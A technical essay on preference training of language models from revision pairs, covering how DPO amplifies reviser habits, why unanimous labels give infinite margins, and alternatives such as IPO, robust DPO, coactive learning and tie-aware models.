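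The same arithmetic applies to real improvements and to faults. If 70% of drafts and 90% of revisions are correct, and nothing else distinguishes them, the ideal model at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a wrong answer about once in 1.7 million attempts. At the same $\beta$, an invented reference that appears in 1% of drafts and 2% of revisions would appear in 92% of the model's answers. Pan and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a model to become much better than its chosen texts. Their formula supports this at $\beta = 1$, but at lower values the optimum goes beyond the revisions, amplifying both their improvements and their faults.

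The result also depends on the reference model. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest making a reference model by first training on the chosen texts. With revision pairs, that model would already use British spelling 40% of the time, and DPO would then raise the figure to 64% even at $\beta = 1$.

A different mismatch arises when the drafts come from another system, as they did in Berger and colleagues' translation data. The ratio $v/d$ then describes how the translators' output differs from that system's. DPO applies the same correction to the model being trained, which may never have had the faults the translators corrected, or may have others they had no chance to correct.

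### What real training changes

The 99.98% figure applies at the optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log odds have to rise by 9.8 in the spelling example. A run that achieves a tenth of that increase leaves British spelling at 40%, the reviser's own rate, while one that achieves half leaves it at 97%. Early stopping can limit a habit, but the loss doesn't indicate that training should stop at 40%.

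Real data also differs from the ideal case because it is finite. A set of 32,000 pairs is enough to estimate how common British spelling is in drafts and in revisions, but not the probability of a whole answer, because nearly every long answer appears only once. Estimates for rare features are also unreliable. A phrase that happens to occur in two revisions and one draft has an estimated ratio of 2, the same as British spelling.

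Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if the data doesn't cover it, but the proof assumes that each text's probability can be adjusted separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all texts, so what it learns from one pair affects its answers to other prompts. This helps when the model learns to check cooking times. But it may instead learn whatever most easily distinguishes revisions from drafts, including surface cues like those researchers have measured in synthetic pairs.

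Independence is the least realistic assumption, since revisers read the draft. When edits depend on the draft, a Bradley–Terry score fits the labels exactly only under a balance condition on how often each text turns into the other. Suppose the reviser changes a quarter of the American-spelled drafts to British spelling and never does the reverse. The rate of British spelling still rises from 20% to 40%, but British spelling now wins every pair in which the spelling differs, instead of 73% of them as under independence, and its best score is no longer finite.

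### Why certain labels have no finite best margin

Suppose people compare the same two answers ten times, and one answer wins seven. A margin of $m$ gives these results a log-likelihood of

$$7\log\sigma(m) + 3\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is highest when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, or $m = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. A larger margin would fit the seven wins better, but it would fit the three losses worse by more than enough to cancel the gain.

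If the answer wins all ten comparisons, the log-likelihood is $10\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps rising as the margin $m$ grows. A margin of 5 gives each win a probability of 99.3%, and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%. No finite margin maximizes the likelihood, so the best estimate is infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, in DPO, an infinite difference in score gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The term meant to keep the model near the reference has no effect on the optimum, because no finite penalty for moving away from the reference can outweigh an infinite reward.

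They confirmed this with a toy model that chose among three answers. In the data, A beat B, A beat C, and B beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every setting of $\beta$. They also show that DPO can drive an answer's probability to zero just because the answer has no recorded win. They expect this to be common when the data is small and the number of possible answers is huge. In revision pairs, a draft has no recorded win unless the same text also appears somewhere as a revision.

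A model that could memorise every pair would also push margins up without limit on judged pairs whose recorded verdicts are unanimous. Even if people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time, and many datasets record only one verdict per pair. Conflict between similar pairs usually limits the margins. When judges disagree about long answers, for example, the model can't satisfy all the verdicts by scoring answers on length. Revision pairs contain such conflicts only where revisers make opposite changes, as in the 12% of independent pairs where the revision had American spelling and the draft British.

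Bradley–Terry scores have finite best values exactly when, however one splits the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item. Statisticians have known this condition since 1957. It is due to Ford, and Hunter (2004) gives it in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses it in terms of a network with an arrow from each winner to the item it beat, and calls the network strongly connected when such chains exist between all items.

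Hunter explains this with sports teams. If the teams in group A won every match against group B, then each doubling of the strength of every team in A makes the results more likely. If the two groups never met, the results can't be used to compare them.

Revision pairs fail the condition in both ways. First, the revisions win every comparison with the drafts. With independent draws, the same text could be a draft in one pair and a revision in another, but this almost never happens with long answers. Second, texts written for different prompts are never compared, although this does no harm in DPO, which uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. Revising the revision adds more comparisons, but the later version still wins each one.

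In sport, playing more matches usually makes the scores finite. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that, in every pair of opponents, each team beats the other at least once. That is enough for finite scores if the schedule connects all the teams. With ten teams, the strongest four times as strong as the weakest, 40 matches per pair make that chance at least 98.8%. The bound relies on the weaker team sometimes winning, but the revision rule always prefers the revision, so running it 40 times on the same pair would produce 40 identical labels.

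In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) connect Ford's condition with "complete separation" in logistic regression, where some set of scores predicts every result correctly and the fitted probabilities reach 1. They remark that a fitting program usually hits its step limit because some of the estimates don't exist.

DPO has the same problem, but it is easy to miss because developers stop training anyway. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and this weight shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large. In the simplest case, with one pair and a constant step size, doubling the number of steps adds only about 0.7 to the margin. The final margin therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a large margin is poor evidence that the revision was much better.

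Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model in the older pipeline prevented the worst of this, though not by design. Developers regularise reward models, so the scores stay finite and the model underfits the labels. The language model then learns from moderate rewards, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model still matters. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

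### Giving the margin a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the unbounded score with the probability that an answer beats a typical alternative. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which the alternative comes from the reference model. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty that $\beta$ scales is always weighed against a finite value.

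Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely before training, and people always prefer the first. Against a randomly drawn answer, the first wins 75% of the time, because half the draws are the second answer, which it always beats, and the other half are identical to it and count as ties, each worth half a win. The second answer wins 25% of the time. The ideal IPO model then gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO would give it 100% in both cases.

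The loss for a recorded pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO penalises a difference above $1/(2\beta)$ as much as one equally far below it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds of the chosen text against the rejected one should grow about 150-fold and then stop. DPO's margin is this difference multiplied by $\beta$, so on that scale IPO's target is always one half.

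IPO keeps the margin between the revision and the original from growing without limit, but it sets the same target margin whether the revision corrects a dangerous error, swaps two synonyms or makes the answer worse. Its derivation also assumes that both answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, which isn't true of revision pairs. Reaching the target therefore no longer guarantees the best trade-off between being preferred and staying close to the reference model.

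Another limitation is that the target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO can reach zero loss and still leave the rejected text more probable than the chosen one. For example, if the draft is $e^8$ times as probable as the revision under the reference model, reaching the target at $\beta = 0.1$ improves the revision's relative probability by a factor of $e^5$, which leaves the draft $e^3$ times as probable.

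IPO does not correct biased data either. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO and IPO with a method that trains the language model to match the scores of an explicit reward model. All three performed similarly on unbiased preferences, but matching a reward model did significantly better than both on biased ones. Systematic bias is the more likely problem with revision pairs, since a reviser who pads one answer will probably pad the next.

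Label smoothing takes a different approach and treats each recorded label as right only with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse this version, which goes by the name of conservative DPO. For a pair with margin $m$ the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The effect is to add imaginary losses to a record of nothing but wins. Just as seven wins in ten give a best margin of $\log(7/3)$, smoothing gives a best margin of

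$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Beyond that point the gradient changes sign and pulls the margin back.

A blind audit could supply $\varepsilon$. In the earlier audit example with 60 losses and no ties, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the target is 0.85. But smoothing treats all 200 pairs as equally likely to be mislabeled, so each bad revision still gets a target of $+0.85$, although its margin should be negative, and each good one gets a weaker push than it should.

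Chowdhury and colleagues criticise smoothing for another reason. They assume that labels flip at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$, below one half, and show that the smoothed loss is a biased estimate of the loss on the true labels. Their robust DPO corrects this by subtracting the loss of the reversed pair:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

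This loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels when averaged over random flips. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it withstood noisy labels better than DPO or smoothing did. Noise still increases the bound on the error by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ a developer needs about six times as much data for the same guarantee.

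Robust DPO suits judged data with random labelling mistakes but is a poor choice for revision pairs. When labels are flipped at random, the wrongly labelled pairs partly cancel the training signal from similar pairs with correct labels, and robust DPO corrects for this by subtracting a scaled loss for the flipped label. When every label favours the revision, there is no cancellation to correct. The weight on each pair still never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.125 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whereas in ordinary DPO it approaches zero as the margin grows. Robust DPO therefore increases these margins faster than ordinary DPO.

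*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also treats flipped labels as the main danger. It reports that DPO is fairly robust to noise in individual texts, especially at a smaller $\beta$, but performs badly when labels are flipped. It proposes a second parameter that changes how much each pair counts. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help with a reviser's habits, though, because a smaller $\beta$ magnifies them.

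The spelling example shows how much the choice of loss affects a habit unrelated to quality. The figures are for independent drafts and revisions, with $\beta = 0.1$ and, where it applies, $\varepsilon = 0.1$. All margins are in DPO's units.

| Loss | Best margin for a pair whose label never varies | Share of answers with British spelling at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None (infinite) | 99.98% |
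| Label smoothing | 2.2 | 99.80% |
| Robust DPO | None (infinite) | 99.999% |
| IPO | 0.5 | 71% |

Smoothing makes almost no difference here, because the conflicting pairs already kept the score for spelling finite. It only lowers British spelling's apparent win rate from 73% to 68%. IPO limits the habit far more, but the ideal IPO model still uses British spelling 71% of the time, well above the reviser's 40%. IPO also limits improvements. Where 70% of drafts and 90% of revisions are correct, the ideal IPO model is right 98% of the time, while the ideal DPO model is almost never wrong.

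If readers who don't care about spelling had judged the same pairs, British spelling would have won half of the pairs where the spelling differed, and all four losses would have left it at 20%.

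## When an edit does reveal a preference

A label fixed in advance can still be good. People who correct an email before sending it want a better email, and they often know things about the recipient that the model doesn't. If their edits usually help, a model can learn from them without anyone comparing the two texts. Two bodies of theory give conditions for this. Coactive learning requires that edits improve drafts by enough on average. The analysis by Misra and colleagues requires a particular pattern in how often each text is edited into each other text, which makes the labels behave like ordinary choices.

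### An edit only has to help a little

In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) describe a system and a user who share a goal. The system can search through many answers, but only the user knows which are valuable, and the user can't look through them all. In each round, the system presents its best guess and the user returns something better. Shivaswamy and Joachims first proposed the model in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), with web search as the main example. The 2015 paper also mentions people who correct a machine-translated wiki page.

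The returned answer doesn't have to be the best one. Let $R$ be the value of an answer to the user, $y$ the draft, $y'$ the revision and $y^*$ the best possible answer. An edit is $\alpha$-informative if it closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the draft and the best answer:

$$R(y') - R(y) \ge \alpha\,\big(R(y^*) - R(y)\big).$$

Suppose a draft is worth 2, its revision 4 and the best answer 10. The edit gains 2 of a possible 8 points, so $\alpha = 0.25$. Because the requirement is a fraction of the gap to the best answer, better drafts need smaller improvements to meet it. An edit that improves a draft from 9.6 to 9.7 also closes a quarter of the gap.

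Real users sometimes make a text worse, so the model subtracts a slack term $\xi$ from the right-hand side. If the edit had lowered the draft from 2 to 1, it would have fallen 3 points short of the required gain of 2, so the slack for that round would be 3. Any sequence of edits fits the definition if the slack is large enough, so the assumption constrains the edits only when the slack is small.

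Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the idea on recordings of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. For each question, they made a "revised" ranking by moving every result the student had clicked to the top, and five assessors judged how relevant the results were. The revised ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, so it won roughly 86% of the comparisons that had a winner. For most of the other queries, the clicks had left the ranking unchanged. The feedback stayed accurate when the experimenters had secretly reversed Google's top ten results. However, no student edited anything, and moving a clicked link up is much simpler than rewriting a paragraph.

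*POLAR* (2022), a software framework for learning preferences in robotics, also counts a user's suggested action as a win over the robot's own, but more cautiously. It gives suggestions a separate noise setting and recommends treating them as noisier than direct comparisons. Berger and colleagues, by contrast, called preferences from translators' edits reliable by construction.

### Why small improvements add up

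Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the theory to language models. Their theorem concerns regret, the average shortfall of the drafts from the best answers over $T$ rounds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(y_t^*) - R(y_t)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{\bar\Delta_T}{\alpha T}.$$

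Here $\bar\Delta_T$ is the learner's total ranking loss. The learner loses the difference between two texts' values when it scores the worse text at least as high as the better one, and gains that difference when it ranks them correctly.

The proof has two steps. First, when an edit closes a quarter of the gap, the gap is at most four times the improvement plus four times the slack. Second, the learner always presents the text it scores highest, so it must have scored the draft at least as high as the revision. If the revision is better, the learner has ranked the pair wrongly, and its ranking loss equals the improvement. Replacing improvements with ranking losses and averaging over all rounds gives the bound. In the example, the improvement and the ranking loss are both 2 and the slack is 0, so the draft's full shortfall is $2/0.25 = 8$.

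Put less formally, if editors can always close a quarter of the gap and they are finding little to improve, the drafts must already be good. The theorem doesn't show that editors will run out of improvements. That depends on the learner's ranking loss growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved this for scores that are weighted sums of known features. Their learner adds the features of the revision to its weights and subtracts those of the draft, and its regret is at most

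$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2BW}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where $B$ caps the size of the feature vectors and $W$ is the size of the true weight vector. Halving the second term takes four times as many rounds, and so does making up for an $\alpha$ that is half as large. They also showed that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, even if every edit produces the best answer. Tucker and colleagues don't expect a comparable formula for neural networks.

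More data doesn't reduce the first term. If the average slack is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the bound stays at or above 2 points however long training lasts. The size of the damage counts, not the number of bad edits, so a reviser who often makes drafts very slightly worse may do less harm than one who occasionally ruins them.

The bound does not require labels to vary, which may seem surprising after the previous section's examples of runaway habits. The difference is that in coactive learning, each new draft comes from the updated model. Suppose a reviser tends to pad answers. In a fixed dataset, the revisions are always longer than the drafts, so every pass over the data pushes the model towards length. In coactive learning, new pairs stop differing in length once the model pads its drafts as much as the reviser would. If the model then goes too far, an editor who dislikes padding will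 cut some, creating a pair that favours the shorter text. A developer who collects edits once and trains on them for several epochs loses this correction, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Learning from weak and wrong edits

Tucker and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called CoRLL. The model samples one or more answers and presents the one with the highest implicit reward. The user improves it, and the algorithm takes a DPO step on each batch of new pairs. They tested it on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone (with a 124-million-parameter model), summarising Reddit posts (7 billion parameters), and answering requests as a helpful assistant (13 billion).

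Human edits would have cost too much, so the researchers used an "expert" model in place of the user. They trained it with DPO on each task's existing preference data and treated its implicit reward as the true value of a text. In the main condition, the expert wrote several new answers and the simulator returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In a second condition, which was closer to editing, the expert rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the draft. The summarisation model learned even when the expert changed only the last five tokens of a summary.

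In the noise-free runs, the simulator dropped any pair in which the expert's answer did not beat the draft. Those pairs are closer to judged pairs than to revision pairs, because the simulator compared the two values before assigning the label. The noisy runs are more relevant here, because when no expert answer beat the draft, the simulator still returned the best of them and labelled it the winner. This happened more often as the drafts improved, until over 35% of labels were wrong on summaries and over 45% on assistant answers.

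The table shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. In the last row, the model being trained wrote both answers and the simulator labelled them correctly.

| Training pairs | Summaries | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer over the draft, wrong labels removed | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Expert's answer over the draft, wrong labels kept | 67.3% | 58.9% |
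| Two of the model's own answers, correctly labelled | 56.0% | 54.4% |

Wrong labels made almost no difference to these win rates, even though they eventually made up a third or more of the data, probably in part because the errors were mild. A mislabelled winner was the best of five answers from a capable expert, so it was often only a little worse than the draft, and in the theorem a small drop in value adds little slack. In the film-review experiment, Tucker and colleagues deliberately injected errors, and CoRLL still learned with about 40% of labels wrong. But there too, the simulator picked the best available answer that was worse than the draft. Neither experiment tested a reviser who confidently adds false statements.

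The lead over the model's own answers is also hard to interpret, because the model was trained on a better writer's text in the first two rows and only on its own in the third. The main results don't include a model trained by SFT on the expert's answers, which would have shown how much of the gain came from good examples and how much from treating them as winners. Tucker and colleagues think the editor's guidance is the main advantage, because an editor can show the model an answer it might never have sampled. In the film-review task, weaker edits slowed learning, but even with the weakest, the model learned as fast as it did from correctly labelled pairs of its own answers.

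### When edits behave like choices

Coactive learning gives a guarantee for a model that keeps receiving new edits. Misra and colleagues study when DPO is a sound way to learn from a fixed log of drafts and edits, which is the more common case.

They start from an ideal model $\pi^*$ that trades off the expected amount of editing $c(y)$ against drift from the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\beta}.$$

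Their central assumption, the balance equation, says that for any two texts $a$ and $b$ written for the same prompt,

$$\frac{q(b \mid a)}{q(a \mid b)} = \frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi^*(a)},$$

where $q(b \mid a)$ is the probability that a user who receives $a$ turns it into $b$. If the ideal model is nine times as likely to write $b$ as $a$, users must change $a$ into $b$ nine times as readily as they change $b$ into $a$.

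Now suppose that a pair contains $a$ and $b$, with the labels removed. Either the model drafted $a$ and the user changed it to $b$, or the reverse happened. The chance that $b$ is the revision, and therefore the winner, is

$$P(b \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,q(b \mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,q(b \mid a) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,q(a \mid b)}.$$

The balance equation allows us to replace $q(b \mid a)$ with $\pi^*(b)$ and $q(a \mid b)$ with $\pi^*(a)$, because only their ratio matters. Dividing the top and bottom by the first term then gives

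$$P(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(a) - c(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the score $-c(y)/\beta$. A text that people would edit less has a higher score.

In the paper's main text, the last line of this derivation lacks the factor $1/\beta$, but the appendix version includes it. If users edit $a$ more than $b$ by 0.22 on average and $\beta = 0.1$, the correct formula gives $b$ a 90% chance of winning, whereas the formula without the factor gives 55%. The appendix also analyses a DPO loss that omits $\beta$, since $\pi^*$ already contains it. With the usual DPO loss and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would raise $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the tenth power, the same kind of overshoot that the density ratio produced for a reviser's habits.

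### What the balance equation demands

In the egg example, suppose the model is equally likely to draft the six-minute and the ten-minute answer. If 45% of users who see ten minutes change it to six, and 5% of those who see six change it to ten, the ratio is nine to one, and the dataset labels six minutes the winner in 90% of the pairs that contain both. The revision wins in every pair, but each answer is sometimes the revision and sometimes the draft, so the best margin is finite.

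Edits that make a text worse must therefore happen now and then. If nobody ever changed six minutes to ten, the ratio would be infinite and the ideal model would have to give the ten-minute answer zero probability, which the formula for $\pi^*$ rules out unless the reference model never writes it either. Reverse edits are plausible for matters of taste in a large population, where some people like a hard yolk and others prefer formal emails. They are much less plausible for spelling mistakes or wrong dates, so the condition is hardest to satisfy for clear corrections, even though their labels are the most likely to be right.

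Edit rates must also balance around every cycle. Suppose users add the tip about cold water to a plain answer 20% of the time, add an explanation to an answer with the tip 20% of the time, and cut an answer with both back to the plain one 20% of the time. Suppose they make each reverse change 10% of the time. Multiplying the rates gives 0.008 in one direction around the cycle and 0.001 in the other. Under the balance equation, the two products must be equal because the ratios of $\pi^*$ cancel around the cycle. So no set of scores can describe these users, even though each edit might look sensible to the person making it.

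Even when some set of scores fits, the equation also requires the scores to reflect the expected amount of editing. In this theory, a good text is one that people leave alone. A user's preference for British spelling counts as genuine because American spelling leads to more editing. That is reasonable for an assistant that serves one person, but less so for a model that will serve everyone.

### Imitation, pairs or the amount of editing

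Misra and colleagues compare SFT and DPO with a third method that uses the same log. The third method learns to predict how much a user will edit each answer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce that amount.

The analysis of SFT also assumes that the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the single best answer. Together with the balance equation, this means that after a round of editing, the distance between the answers and the ideal ones is at most $1-\gamma$ times what it was. If the model's answers start at a distance of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the revisions are at most 0.3 from the ideal when $\gamma$ is 0.5, but may still be 0.54 away when $\gamma$ is 0.1. SFT learns to write like the revisions, so more data can't remove the remaining distance. The assumption is hard to meet for long answers, because an editor who changes a few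 words has no chance of turning a bad essay into the best possible one.

Their bound for DPO has no such remainder. If the balance equation holds, DPO reaches the ideal model with enough pairs, however timid the editors are. The number of pairs needed depends on coverage, which is how well the data represents the answers the trained model might give. It also rises steeply with the largest margin the model can assign. With everything else fixed, raising that margin from 1 to 5 multiplies the number needed by almost 900, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large margins and differences in score become hard to detect.

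The third method needs a reference model that already writes ideal answers reasonably often, and an editing cost that is simple to predict. Unlike DPO, it can also use unedited drafts, as examples with an editing cost of zero.

| Method | Main obstacle | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on revisions | Revisions that are still far from ideal | Thorough editors |
| DPO on revision pairs | Poor coverage and large margins | Partial edits, with pairs that cover the model's likely answers |
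| Learning from the amount of editing | A complicated cost, or a reference model that rarely writes ideal answers | A simple cost and a good reference model |

The guarantee for DPO is weaker for real edits than it first appears. One step of the proof treats each revision as a fresh draw from the ideal model, as if the user had ignored the draft. In Misra and colleagues' example of a user who satisfies their assumptions, the user also ignores the draft, picking the best answer with some extra probability and otherwise picking at random. Real editors keep most of the draft's wording, so their pairs compare only similar answers. Measuring coverage on the pairs that editors actually produce would repair the proof, but the constant would usually be larger, so the guarantee would require more data.

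### A test with thorough and partial editors

To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues gave a simulated user, the model Qwen 3 32B, hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "question answering style" that varied with the kind of source document. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts. A thorough editor revised each draft to satisfy every preference, while a partial editor chose only a few to satisfy. The logs contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails for each kind of editor. The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The score is the amount of editing divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better and a complete rewrite can exceed 1.

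| Training | Summaries, thorough editor's log | Summaries, partial editor's log | Emails, thorough editor's log | Emails, partial editor's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The results on summaries roughly match the theory. SFT did much better than DPO when the editor had been thorough, and DPO did better when the editor had made only partial changes. But SFT's score of 0.93 with partial changes varied by 0.19 across three training runs, so DPO's lead there could be chance. The lead almost disappeared when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user, with SFT scoring 0.77 and DPO 0.78. On emails, DPO beat SFT with both kinds of editor, which supports training on pairs but doesn't show the predicted switch.

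DPO's score of 1.08 on summaries means its drafts needed more editing than those of the untrained model. Misra and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. They trimmed repetitive passages from every method's output before scoring. They also chose each method's settings by the probability the trained model assigned to held-out revisions. SFT maximises this probability, so choosing settings this way may have led to poor ones for DPO.

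Using both losses cut the score on summaries to 0.21, far below either method alone. The SFT loss raises the probability of the revision itself, while the DPO loss only raises it relative to the draft. On emails, the combination was no better than DPO with thorough editors and clearly worse with partial ones. Misra and colleagues suspect they weighted the SFT loss poorly. As an alternative, they kept all three trained models and let an algorithm choose among them during use, based on how much the user edited each one's answers. This approach's largest gap from the best method in any column was 0.159, nearly the same as the combined loss's 0.161.

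They didn't implement the third method or measure whether their simulated users satisfied the balance equation. A model given the hidden preferences would presumably rarely edit a text away from them, so the experiment probably tests DPO where the theory doesn't strictly apply. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) add in *Actionable Feedback* that the edits in Gao and colleagues' original setting aren't based on how real users edit.

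### A correction as a choice among possible edits

Both theories describe an edit as a step towards something better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggest asking what else the person could have done. They study how robots can learn from people, and treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They assume that the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its value. In an ordinary comparison, the options are the two items shown. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the options are all the pushes the person could have given.

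They distinguish two readings of a correction. Read as an "improvement", it is a choice between the original and the improved version, which gives an ordinary preference pair. Read as a "correction" in their fuller sense, it is a choice among all the changes the person could have made, so the learner can also infer something about what the person left alone.

Suppose that the editor of the egg answer could fix the time, delete the tip about cold water, do both or do neither, and that fixing the time adds 2 points. The editor fixes the time and keeps the tip. The table gives the probability of that result if the tip adds 1 point and if it subtracts 1 point.

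| Reading of the edit | Tip is useful | Tip is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between the draft and the revision | 88% | 88% |
| Choice among all four versions | 64% | 24% |

Under the first reading, the edit provides no evidence about the tip, because both texts contain it. Under the second, keeping the tip is almost three times as likely if it is useful as if it is not. Treating an edit as a revision pair therefore loses some of the evidence in it.

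The richer reading depends on knowing what the editor considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can't observe an implicit set of options and may get it wrong. If a hurried editor looked only at the cooking time, the tip survived because the editor never considered it. A learner that assumed the editor had weighed all four options would wrongly infer that the editor approved of the tip. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such mistakes for robots and finds that their effects depend on the kind of error, and that some kinds neither help nor hurt on average. For partial edits, the simple pair is the safer reading because it requires only that the editor preferred the revision to the draft.

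An edit reveals a preference for the new version over the draft only if the editor could have kept the draft. A person correcting an email can send it unchanged, so a change is evidence that they thought the new version was worth the effort. A model told to "improve this answer" may not have that option in practice. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4 edited answers that already met the user's taste. The revision may then be the best change the model considered and still be worse than the draft.

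An editor may also use information that the model never had. Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 clinical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support, such as a recent test result. These edits may well improve the note, but a model that learns to write such notes from the same input can only make up the test results.

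Since they couldn't release the clinical notes, Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions in a public database. Three small models drafted summaries of each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the clinician had written. SFT on these revisions brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' on several measures, but also increased unsupported content. The researchers then split each revision into separate changes, undid those that were unsupported or only reflected one clinician's style, and trained on the result. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. Unfiltered revision pairs would probably also increase unsupported content under DPO, because the unsupported details appear in the chosen texts but not the rejected ones.

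## Ties and cycles among revised texts

A win-or-lose label can't record a tie between two equally good texts, and giving each text a single score rules out representing a cycle, in which each text beats the one before it but the last loses to the first. Editing makes both more likely, because small changes produce texts of nearly equal quality and revisers with different aims can undo each other's work.

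### Two models with room for a tie

Suppose judges compare 100 revisions with their drafts and find 50 better, 35 equal and 15 worse. The revision rule records 100 wins and no losses, which no finite score gap can fit. A developer who wanted to keep the Bradley–Terry model could drop the ties, which leaves 50 wins to 15 and a best-fitting score gap of 1.20. Counting each tie as half a win for each side instead gives 67.5 to 32.5 and a gap of 0.73. Neither version can predict a tie.

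Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, revive two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that can. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences and will declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold $\alpha$. Write $\lambda = e^r$ for the strength of a text with score $r$, and $\phi = e^\alpha$. Their model is

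$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \phi\lambda_2} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\phi^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\phi\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\phi\lambda_1)}.$$

A text now needs a lead of $\alpha$, rather than any lead at all, to win half of its comparisons.

Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property that this model gives up, namely that a text's wins and losses against another stand in the same ratio as the two strengths. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

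$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

For the 100 revisions, Davidson's model gives a score gap of $\log(50/15) \approx 1.20$ and a tie parameter of $\nu = 35/\sqrt{50 \times 15} \approx 1.28$. Chen and colleagues write $2\nu$ in place of $\nu$, so their parameter would be 0.64. In the Rao–Kupper model, a 50% win rate means the gap equals $\alpha$, and a 15% loss rate means the gap plus $\alpha$ is $\log(85/15) \approx 1.73$, so the gap and $\alpha$ are each about 0.87.

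| Treatment of the 100 pairs | Best score gap | Predicted ties |
|---|---|---|
| Every revision wins | None (infinite) | 0% |
| Ties dropped | 1.20 | 0% |
| Ties split into half-wins | 0.73 | 0% |
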